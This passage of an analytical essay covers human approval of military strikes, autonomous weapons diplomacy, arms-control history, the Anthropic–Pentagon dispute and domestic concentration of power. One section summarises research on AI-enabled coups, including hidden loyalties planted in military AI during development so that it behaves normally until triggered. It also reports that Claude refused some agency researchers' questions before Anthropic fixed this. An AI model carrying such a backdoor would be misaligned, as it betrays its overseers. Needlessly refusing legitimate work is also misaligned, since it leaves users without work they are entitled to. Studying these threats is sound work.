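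Scarcity matters much less for small drones that cost a few hundred dollars. If one in three hits a decoy, the army loses little. Cheap weapons weaken this reason for approval, just as they weaken a rich opponent's advantage. According to LB.ua, Fedorov's ministry rewards verified hits with points that units exchange for more drones. This gives crews an incentive to strike often, but the points require proof, usually video, which favours drones whose operators can see what they hit.

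### Approving a zone or a type of target

A weaker state that cannot check each strike can approve a class of strikes beforehand. Air forces have long used "kill boxes", areas in which pilots may attack without asking the ground commander each time. A commander could let drones attack armoured vehicles autonomously within one strip of ground for two hours. In Ukraine, the strip within about a dozen kilometres of the front is already so dangerous that few civilians drive there, although some still live in its towns.

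How well this works depends more on the zone than on the software. Suppose a drone recognises 95 percent of tanks and mistakes 5 percent of other vehicles for tanks. In an area with 20 tanks and 180 other vehicles, it attacks 19 tanks and 9 other vehicles, so about a third of its strikes are wrong. In an area with 20 tanks and 10 other vehicles, about one strike in forty is wrong. The same drone can therefore be acceptable at a front with few other vehicles but not ten kilometres further back, where there are many more.

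The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended rules along these lines in 2021. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit the others by type of target, place, duration and number of strikes. Under such rules, people still decide whether to allow force in a given situation, but they don't approve each target. Like any advance approval, this one can go out of date, for instance when refugees or ambulances enter the zone. A short time limit helps but requires more frequent approvals.

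States can also save time by delegating decisions to officers in the field. Taiwan's defence ministry said in 2025 that if China attacked suddenly, units would carry out their missions under decentralised command without waiting for orders. A human officer on the spot would still make each decision, but superiors could not veto it. The danger is that a nervous captain might mistake an exercise for an attack, since Chinese forces regularly train close to the island.

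### Keeping the veto for the gravest strikes

A state can also reserve its slowest approval for the few strikes that could widen the war, such as attacks on an enemy's capital, leaders, nuclear forces or warning radars. Most of these strikes are against fixed targets and take weeks to plan, so waiting for approval adds little delay. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at several air bases deep inside Russia with drones smuggled in on trucks. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that the planning had taken about a year and a half and that each of the 117 drones had its own operator. Some drones reportedly switched to automatic guidance when they lost the signal. Even while fighting for its survival, Ukraine had ample time to decide on a highly escalatory strike.

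It is hard to know in advance which strikes are severe. The bombers had been launching missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they were also part of Russia's nuclear force. A front-line crew that destroys a radar may not know that the radar warns of nuclear missiles. A list of protected places and target types can settle many such cases beforehand. The list can be built into software, so a drone could be programmed not to attack inside a marked area even without a link to its operator.

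Sometimes an ally holds a veto over a state's use of force. Western governments restricted how Ukraine could use the missiles they supplied, and the United States did not let it fire its longest-range American missiles into Russia until November 2024. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had set up a new review of such strikes and had refused at least one. Washington was worried about escalation with Russia, and Ukraine accepted the delay because it needed the missiles. Ukraine also built its own long-range drones and missiles, which it could launch without an ally's approval.

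## Does a dominant state gain by binding itself?

Ukraine accepted an American veto over some of its missile strikes because it needed the missiles. A dominant state rarely needs anything that badly from another government, so it has to expect some other benefit before it limits its own use of force. A state with military slack loses little by accepting such limits, but it still needs a reason to do so. Writers on hegemonic restraint mainly suggest two benefits. Weaker states may cooperate more willingly, and rivals may still follow the same rules after they have caught up.

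### Why weaker states might cooperate

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the best-known case for the first benefit in *After Victory* (2001), which compares what the winners did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The winner of a great war is far stronger than everyone else, but its lead will shrink.
2. If it rules by threats, it has to watch, pay or punish weaker states one by one, and they may join together against it.
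3. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate them, or that it will go home and leave them unprotected.
4. The winner can offer a bargain in which it accepts limits on its power, through institutions where the others have a say, and they accept its leadership.
5. Institutions are hard to take apart, so the arrangement still serves the winner after its lead has faded.

The fourth step is the most doubtful, because weaker states have to believe the offer. Ikenberry thinks they are more likely to believe a democracy, since foreigners can follow its debates and lobby its officials, and its policies seldom change suddenly.

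Ikenberry's strongest example is NATO. The allies got a say in when the alliance fights, and the United States got access to bases, ports and airspace close to its main rival. This access is valuable. When American bombers flew from Britain to attack Libya in April 1986, France and Spain refused to let them cross their territory, which added more than 2,000 miles to the round trip. In Ikenberry's view, the allied vetoes that slowed the Kosovo campaign were part of what the United States gave in return for such access.

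But Western Europe also feared the Soviet Union, so it might have accepted American leadership on worse terms. A leader's attempt to bind the state can also fail at home. President Woodrow Wilson designed the League of Nations partly to commit the United States to the peace, but in 1919 the Senate refused to join.

### Rules for a later, more equal world

The second benefit comes later. A leading state adopts a rule and persuades others that respectable armies follow it, and its rivals still follow the rule once they are equally strong. This works only if the rule lasts until then and rivals obey it more than they otherwise would have.

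Suppose a leading state loses 2 units a year by following a human-approval rule during the ten years it is ahead, and 5 a year during the next ten, when it faces an equal. If the rival obeys the rule in those later years, the leader gains 10 a year, for a total gain of 100 against a loss of 70. If the rival cheats and the leader notices at once, the leader drops the rule and has lost only the 20 from the first decade. The leader then gains on average if the chance of obedience is above 40 percent. If the leader can't detect cheating, it keeps following the rule and loses 70, so the chance has to be above 70 percent.

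A dominant state takes much less risk in adopting the rule if it can later leave. But the option to leave makes the rule less reassuring to other states, which weakens Ikenberry's bargain.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. No treaty required this, and the Soviet Union had offered nothing in return.

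The United States gave up very little by renouncing biological weapons. Commanders had little use for germs, which act slowly and can be carried by the wind to the wrong people, and nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that biological weapons could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing and that American research was showing them how. The strongest state has the most to lose from weapons that make strength matter less, so renouncing them helped protect the American lead.

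Nixon's statement also left out tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam. That December the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that international law already banned the use of all such chemicals in war. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons probably helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and which nearly every state has since joined. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, wrote after defecting that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement.

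So the rule neither reassured nor bound the main rival. It may have had more effect on other countries, since no government now openly claims to have biological weapons, although many would have found little use for them anyway. The United States still gained, because a state that gives up almost nothing by adopting a rule benefits even if few others obey it. The case is much weaker evidence about rules that would make a state give up something it needs in wartime.

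### Landmines and the realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power, doubt that a dominant state will keep to limits that hurt it. Kenneth Waltz, who argued that strength gives states time, also argues in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that unbalanced power endangers others whoever holds it, because nothing outside the state stops it from misusing that power. In his view, international institutions mostly do what the strong states behind them want.

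Waltz also answers the point about democracies by noting that the United States undermined Chile's elected president, Salvador Allende, because its leaders thought his government was taking a wrong turn. He quotes Immanuel Kant's remark that a more powerful neighbour may injure a weaker country merely by its condition, "prior to any action at all". If Kant is right, promises of good behaviour can't remove the weaker country's fear, because it comes from the neighbour's strength.

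The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines fits this view fairly well. President Clinton had called for eventually eliminating these mines in 1994, and the United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo. It wanted an exception for South Korea, where mines would slow a North Korean attack on Seoul, and another for some mines that protect anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, and the treaty allows no reservations. In December 1997, 122 states signed it without the United States.

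Even so, the treaty seems to have affected American behaviour. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although its policy has changed several times. President Obama limited their use to Korea in 2014, Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden sent the mines to Ukraine, even though Ukraine had joined the treaty.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. They had kept the ban while they felt safe, and decided to leave after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them feel threatened. This is some of the clearest evidence that weaker states find it hard to keep limits under threat. But the treaty slowed their exit, because withdrawal takes six months, and a state at war when the notice expires remains bound until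 the war ends.

### Promises that a signature can cancel

A self-imposed rule has no such delay. Suppose a small country gains 10 from hosting a dominant state's air base but loses 40 if the dominant state abuses its position, say by launching a war from the base that leads to missile strikes on the host. The host should accept the base only if the chance of abuse is below 25 percent. If the chance is 40 percent without a rule on the use of force and 10 percent with one, it should accept only with the rule. But if the host thinks the next government is as likely to cancel the rule as to keep it, the average chance is 25 percent, and the rule is no longer enough to make hosting worthwhile.

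The United States has changed its rules on drone strikes every time the White House has switched parties since 2013, so a cautious ally should probably assume even worse odds.

In a 1997 article on signalling, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a commitment believable. A government can "tie its hands", so that breaking its word later would harm it, or "sink costs" by giving up something now that it cannot recover. A law, a treaty or an ally's veto ties hands. Nixon's order sank costs, because the Army destroyed its germ stocks and lost factories that would take years to replace.

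Human approval is hard to protect in the second way. A software update may be enough to let a drone act without a person's permission, and foreigners would not see the change. The main remaining options are laws, treaties and vetoes held by other people. Governments are reluctant to accept these because of the same features that make them believable.

### Should the stronger side have heavier duties?

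Lawyers have asked whether strong states should have to restrain themselves, whether or not they benefit. Blum (2011), in *On a Differential Law of War*, starts from trade and climate agreements, which often impose heavier obligations on rich countries than on poor ones. The laws of war, by contrast, bind both sides equally, even when one is stronger. The only explicit exception she finds, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, favours the strong by letting five powers have nuclear weapons.

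Negotiators could write heavier duties for stronger armies into the rules, or prosecutors could enforce the same rules more strictly against them. Blum thinks it is politically easiest to imagine courts and critics taking into account what each army can do when they apply the existing standards. The duties to avoid excessive harm to civilians and to take precautions before an attack are vague enough to allow this.

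Her first argument concerns welfare. If a rich army can save a civilian at less sacrifice than a poor one, asking more of the rich army should save more lives, much as it makes sense to cut pollution where that is cheapest. But the weaker side may exploit the rule. If a strict rule halves civilian deaths per strike, but the enemy moves its fighters into apartment blocks so that twice as many strikes take place near civilians, the rule saves nobody. Weaker states might also go to war more readily if they expect an opponent bound by stricter rules. Blum concludes that nobody can predict the overall effect, which depends on the rule, the kind of war and how tempted the weaker side is to cheat.

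The other arguments concern fairness. Perhaps those who have more should contribute more, those who caused a harm should repair it, or anyone who can rescue a stranger at small risk should do so. Blum notes that people usually make these arguments about fellow citizens or the world's poor, and seldom about an enemy's population. Whether they apply there depends on whether an enemy civilian counts the same as one's own. If so, it is hard to explain why a strong army should not take more time to check a target, though the argument may seem weaker to those who think the citizens of a democracy share responsibility for its wars.

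Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, objected on the blog Opinio Juris that Blum's proposal ignores which side is in the right. It would have put heavier duties on Russia when it invaded Ukraine, but also on the United States after al-Qaeda attacked it in 2001. If the weaker side is the aggressor, the rule helps it and may encourage other aggressors.

In *A Response to Kevin Jon Heller by Gabriella Blum*, Blum largely accepts the moral point. She wanted to test whether power alone could justify different duties, and she thinks duties based on power have a better chance in practice. Strong states sometimes accept higher standards, but hardly any government will admit that its war is unjust and take on heavier burdens for that reason. She adds that equal rules may deter a weak state with a just cause from fighting a stronger aggressor. Heavier duties on strong states therefore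 look risky if the aim is fewer wars, but the case against them is less clear if the aim is fewer unjust wars.

Ian Henderson made what may be the most useful point for approval chains in a comment under her reply. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to check their targets and to take "all feasible" steps to limit harm to civilians. What is feasible depends on the attacker's means, so an army with spare analysts and hours of drone video arguably has to use them, and so has to check more than a militia with one pair of binoculars. If so, a dominant state that skips a check it has the means to make may already be breaking the law. But commanders judge what is feasible, and courts rarely review their judgments.

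### What states have accepted on autonomous weapons

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that misbehave. It is not legally binding and does not require a person to approve each strike. China and Russia have not endorsed it. An early version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear launch, but the final version left it out.

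The declaration looks like an attempt by the United States to set non-binding norms while it is ahead. Creutz (2026), in the Finnish Institute of International Affairs paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, reads it as a sign that Washington would not accept a treaty.

The UN General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each resolution before the full Assembly does.

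| First Committee vote | For | Against | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | Against | Against | Abstained |

India voted against in 2023 and abstained a year later, as did Israel and Iran. The United States changed sides under Trump. Support rose again in October 2026, to 163 states, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban. The new resolution called for states to negotiate an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

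Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the real negotiations take place in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be legally binding. The draft came closest to requiring a human in the loop in a provision that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike, but the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported in September that American and Russian delegates had removed it.

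The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding treaty, but the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology is moving faster than diplomacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

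News reports differ on who was responsible for the lack of a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of the treaty plan. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of dragging out the talks, while the American delegation sought wording everyone could accept. But the United States also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate, according to the same report. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement too.

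### Why the support comes mostly from smaller arsenals

About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, and most of them have small armed forces and no advanced drone industry. Many would give up nothing, and the rules would restrain armies that might one day attack them. Similarly, no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them. For many governments, a vote for a ban is therefore weak evidence of restraint, although it may also reflect real conviction.

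Arsenal size explains only part of the pattern. Belgium is in NATO and wants a treaty. South Korea and Israel are much smaller than the great powers but, as Creutz notes, invest heavily in autonomous weapons, and both face enemies close by. Ukraine and China expressed support for a new protocol, or readiness to support one. Ukraine uses more drones than almost anyone, but its rules already require a person to verify the target, so it might lose little from a treaty. China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons would exempt nearly everything it builds. Because Russia is almost certain to block a treaty, any government could support one in Geneva without expecting to have to comply with it.

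The dominant state's refusal is harder to explain on Ikenberry's theory, because if the United States expects its lead to shrink, it should want to lock in the rules now. Meselson's argument about germs seems to apply too, since cheap autonomous drones would help poor states and armed groups hurt a rich navy. But unlike biological weapons, autonomous weapons are also useful to the United States. American officials also expect rivals to cheat, and they have some reason to, given the Soviet record.

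Creutz points out that the same convention banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Great powers accepted that rule in 1995 and gave up little by doing so. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be possible on similar terms if armies decided they mainly needed autonomy against vehicles, missiles and drones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the United States had to decide whether a private company could limit its use of force. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth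 declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes that label as historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors then could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and kill targets without human involvement. He also argued that AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up with this.

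The Pentagon argues that the government should decide how to use what it buys, as long as the use is legal, and that a private supplier should have no say in operations. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that the company's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development, and that most of the Pentagon's suppliers are weapons developers. If he is right about the terms, they prohibit much more than the two uses that the court cases describe.

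The government had designated the company under two laws, and the courts have split over them:

- In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, blocked one designation for good. As MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports, she found that the government was punishing the company for criticising it. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but had no real evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its software. Hegseth had also considered forcing the company to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought it dangerous.
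- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the words quoted by ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The second court had fairly thin evidence. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that one potential operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals, and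 that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The court still thought Anthropic could influence the model through training and updates.

A president can cancel a self-imposed rule with a signature but cannot cancel a supplier's limit that way, and the Pentagon objects to supplier limits for this reason. These limits still bind the state only loosely, because the company can change its terms and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. Foreign governments would be unwise to rely on them.

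The limits may also have hindered the military only slightly. *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, from The Week, reports that in March the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, weeks after declaring it a risk. This suggests that Claude still had many military uses despite the two exclusions, although the broader limits Michael described could matter more.

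Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition, warning that no company can promise safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may put it on a blacklist (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A think tank close to Trump sided with the government, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026).

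On 18 November the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November the full court did not seem to have decided whether to rehear the case, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its contractors' work.

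## Are the states that can afford vetoes best placed to concentrate power at home?

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, including mass surveillance of Americans, which concerns a government's power over its own citizens. A state strong enough to accept slow approval of force abroad may also have a leader who could learn to rule without anyone's consent. If so, citizens most need limits on government power in the states that can most easily accept them.

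The argument has three premises:

1. Dominance brings large automated forces, because a rich state can build more of them.
2. Automated forces need few willing people.
3. A ruler who needs few willing people can ignore everyone else.

The premise about dominance is the weakest. Ukraine automates because it is short of soldiers, and Steckler found that decades of dominance had slowed the American military. The other two premises are not about dominance, so even if both are true, they may apply just as well to a poor dictatorship.

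### How many people have to agree

In 1788 James Madison, later the American president, argued in Federalist No. 46 that citizens need not fear a federal army. He wrote that no country could keep more than one person in a hundred under arms, which for the United States meant 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers. They would face state militias of nearly half a million men.

Under Lanchester's square law, each of 30,000 soldiers would have to be about 280 times as effective as a militiaman to make that fight even. Drones make an even fight much easier to achieve, because they add fighters instead of improving them. If one soldier controls 17 drones and each drone is a match for a militiaman, 30,000 soldiers are enough. Armies are far from that ratio today, since a typical attack drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. But Madison's limit came from the size of the population, which doesn't limit how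 many drones factories can build.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the number of people could fall to a handful if AI replaced both the soldiers who carry out a coup and the officials who run the state afterwards. The paper, from the research organisation Forethought, describes three dangers:

- A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally, whatever the law says.
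- Someone could hide a loyalty in the systems during development, so that they behave normally until the coup begins.
- A few people, such as the leaders of an AI company, could have much stronger AI than everyone else and use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

No army has AI this capable, but according to the paper, a small force may be enough if the rest of the armed forces do not intervene.

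The more units a ruler has to spare, the less protection commanders provide by refusing orders. Suppose he needs 20 units to seize the capital, and each commander has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. With exactly 20 units, he has a 12 percent chance that enough will obey, but with 25 the chance rises to 97 percent. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters. The Communist Party jailed him, and his army went in under someone else.

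In practice, when some officers refuse an order, others refuse too. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within a day. Machines running the same software would not persuade each other this way, and would probably all obey or all refuse, depending on who wrote their instructions.

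Holding power for decades takes more people than seizing it. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 inhabitants. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of their work. Such software may matter more for domestic power than armed drones, since a government that finds its opponents early seldom has to shoot at crowds.

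### Armies that weighed on their own citizens

Older theories about war and liberty mostly concern how much a state demands from its own people when it fights. The German historian Otto Hintze argued in a 1906 lecture that continental states such as Prussia, with enemies across open borders, needed large standing armies. Their kings then used the soldiers and tax collectors to override the assemblies that had limited them. England, protected by the sea, relied on its navy, which Hintze compared to a mailed fist that reaches into the world but is little use against an enemy at home.

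*The Military Revolution and Political Change* (Brian Downing, 1992) found that early modern states could fight many wars and keep their medieval constitutions if they did not have to draw heavily on their own populations for men and money. Sweden made German lands pay for much of its fighting in the Thirty Years' War, the Dutch had trade, rivers and allies, and both kept their assemblies. France and Prussia raised men and money at home and became absolute monarchies.

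Poland also kept its assembly, but from 1652 a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do this, Poland never raised an army to match its neighbours', and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the country between 1772 and 1795. This is perhaps history's clearest case of a distributed veto that was too dangerous for a weak state. But the veto stopped the state from raising an army, which is different from stopping it from using one against its citizens.

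Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's *Taxing the Rich* (2016) reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the twentieth century. It compared 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly after mobilising for mass war. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent before the First World War to 77 percent in 1918. People argued that if the state conscripted workers' sons, it should conscript wealth too. Governments often extended the vote on similar grounds, as in 1918, when the British Parliament gave it to nearly all adult men and most women over 30.

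Heavy mobilisation therefore destroyed constitutions in one account and won concessions in the other, probably because different kinds of people served. A Prussian peasant served under officers from the landowning class and had no party or newspaper to represent him, while a British conscript in 1916 often had a trade union and sometimes a vote. Mass armies seem to strengthen citizens who can already organise. The huge armies of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union won their soldiers no say in government.

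The period of mass armies may also have been short. Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato studied 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000 and concluded that railways made mass armies possible, by moving and feeding them, and that missiles and other precise long-range weapons later made them unnecessary. Automated forces would continue this trend, relieving citizens of the burden that Hintze and Downing feared but also taking away the service that Scheve and Stasavage think gave citizens a claim on the state.

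### Fear, money and generals

Harold Lasswell, an American political scientist, worried more about the effects of fear. *The Garrison State* (1941) describes a future in which constant danger of war, especially from the air, makes "specialists on violence" the most powerful group in society. They would rule through propaganda, compulsory work and the suppression of opposition, even in countries that had been democracies. Lasswell presented this as a possibility to guard against, not a prediction.

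Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains why the United States did not become a garrison state during the Cold War. Americans disliked taxes and central power, and Congress gave them many ways to resist. It rejected universal military training, limited spending, and left most weapons production to private firms. Conscription ended in 1973. Friedberg thinks these limits helped the United States win, because the Soviet Union became something like a garrison state and exhausted its economy.

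The limits worked because the government had to ask for soldiers and money. Automated forces need few soldiers, and defence now takes a smaller share of the economy. American defence spending was about 14 percent of GDP at the height of the Korean War. In 2025 it was 3.1 percent, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets. Voters have less reason to object to an army that doesn't draft their sons or take much of their income. But Congress still has to approve the budget, so Friedberg's strongest limit remains as long as the president obeys spending laws.

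Michael Desch's *Civilian Control of the Military* (1999) implies that dominance, by reducing foreign threats, makes generals harder to control. Desch argued that elected leaders control their generals best when the country faces a serious foreign threat and little unrest at home, because soldiers and politicians then share a purpose. Control is worst when the danger is mainly domestic, and uneven when there is little danger of either kind. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, senior American officers openly resisted President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve, and he settled for a compromise.

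A general who resists the president may be defending the constitution or violating it. If software replaced most officers, civilian control in Desch's sense would improve, because there would be fewer officers to lobby Congress. But the change would also remove the people most able to refuse an illegal order.

### Speed and distance

Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) is a history of the idea that free states face two dangers, attack from outside and domination from inside, and that measures against one often worsen the other. Madison and Hamilton wanted the American states to unite partly so that they would not arm against each other and acquire standing armies like Europe's. Hamilton warned in Federalist No. 8 that people who live in constant danger eventually accept "the risk of being less free". Union and the Atlantic kept the United States safe without a large army for most of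 its first century.

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons reopened the problem of concentrated power at home. He argues that they are despotic by nature because one person decides quickly whether to use them, and nearly everyone affected has no say. Automated weapons that need quick orders would extend this arrangement to conventional war.

The French philosopher Montesquieu blamed distant wars for the fall of the Roman Republic. In his 1734 book on the Romans' greatness and decline, he wrote that soldiers who spent years campaigning beyond the Alps and the sea stopped thinking of themselves as citizens and looked to their general alone. In 88 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla became the first general to march his army on Rome. According to the ancient historian Appian, all but one of his senior officers deserted because they would not attack their own country. The soldiers followed him anyway, partly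 because they hoped for plunder in the war he was about to command.

These theories give quite different predictions for a dominant state with automated forces:

| Theory | Prediction | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hintze, Downing | The constitution survives, because war asks little of citizens | The forces are hard to use at home |
| Scheve and Stasavage | Citizens gradually lose bargaining power | Military service was what earned it |
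| Lasswell | Power shifts to military specialists only if people feel constantly threatened | Dominance makes them feel safe |
| Friedberg | The limits hold | The legislature still controls the money |
| Desch | Generals become harder to control | Officers still matter |
| Deudney | Power gathers around whoever gives the fastest orders | The orders really have to be fast |
| Montesquieu | Whoever commands the forces abroad can turn them on the capital | They obey a person and not an office |

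Hintze's reassurance that a navy is hard to use against people at home seems the least likely to carry over to the new forces, because a small drone that hunts soldiers near the front could also hunt protesters in a city. His argument holds better the more those forces consist of submarines, ships and long-range missiles.

### Libya, 2011

American strength abroad has already weakened a veto at home. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives the president 60 days to withdraw forces from "hostilities" unless Congress authorises the war, and up to 30 more if the troops need the time to leave safely. President Obama notified Congress on 21 March 2011, two days after the United States and its allies began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. The 60 days ended on 20 May without authorisation from Congress, but the bombing continued until the end of October.

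Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the administration before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June. He argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities because its mission, the danger to American forces, the risk of escalation and the means used were all limited. By then NATO was in command, and the United States mostly refuelled aircraft and collected intelligence, though its planes and drones still carried out some strikes. No American had died, and Libyan forces had little ability to shoot back. The White House estimated the cost through September at $1.1 billion, about what the Pentagon then spent in half a day.

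Koh had some precedents. Congress had left "hostilities" undefined, and President Ford's lawyers had told it in 1975 that the word meant active exchanges of fire. Critics had at least three good answers:

- The House committee that drafted the law explained in 1973 that it had chosen "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", to include confrontations in which nobody had fired yet.
- Louis Fisher, who had advised Congress on war powers for decades, told the same Senate committee that on Koh's reading a country with superior forces could pulverise another without any hostilities taking place.
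- The executive normally follows the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on such questions. The New York Times reported that its acting head, Caroline Krass, and the Pentagon's chief lawyer, Jeh Johnson, both thought the bombing counted as hostilities. Obama preferred the advice of Koh and the White House counsel.

Congress did not use its veto either. On 24 June the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. Ten members sued the president, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October because they lacked standing.

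President Clinton's lawyers had found a way round the law that did not depend on dominance. When the Kosovo campaign also passed the 60-day limit, they argued that Congress had authorised it by funding it. But Koh's argument is available only to a state whose enemy cannot hurt its forces, and it becomes stronger as machines replace people. On his reasoning, a war fought entirely by drones against a weak country might never count as hostilities, however many people it killed.

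The Trump administration has since revived the argument. In September 2025 it began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs from South America. In early November, as the 60 days ran out, the Washington Post reported that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities because the people on the boats could not endanger American forces. The strikes had killed more than 60 people by then. A bipartisan bill that three senators introduced in 2021 would have defined hostilities to include remote strikes, but it did not pass.

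None of this happened because time was short. Congress can debate and vote on a war well within 60 days, and neither Libya nor the boats threatened to defeat the United States in the meantime.

### The ten largest military spenders

If dominance helped rulers concentrate power, the biggest military spenders should tend to be less democratic. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four classes using expert ratings from the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive, an electoral autocracy has elections that are not free and fair, and an electoral democracy has free and fair elections. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that can check the executive, so it has the strongest vetoes at home. The report also gives each country a score from 0 to 1 that combines elections with those checks.

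| Country | Military spending, 2025 ($ billion) | Share of GDP | Regime class, 2025 | Liberal democracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 954 | 3.1% | Electoral democracy | 0.57 |
| China | 336 | 1.7% | Closed autocracy | lowest tenth |
| Russia | 190 | 7.5% | Electoral autocracy | lowest tenth |
| Germany | 114 | 2.3% | Liberal democracy | 0.78 |
| India | 92 | 2.3% | Electoral autocracy | 0.26 |
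| United Kingdom | 89 | 2.4% | Electoral democracy | 0.69 |
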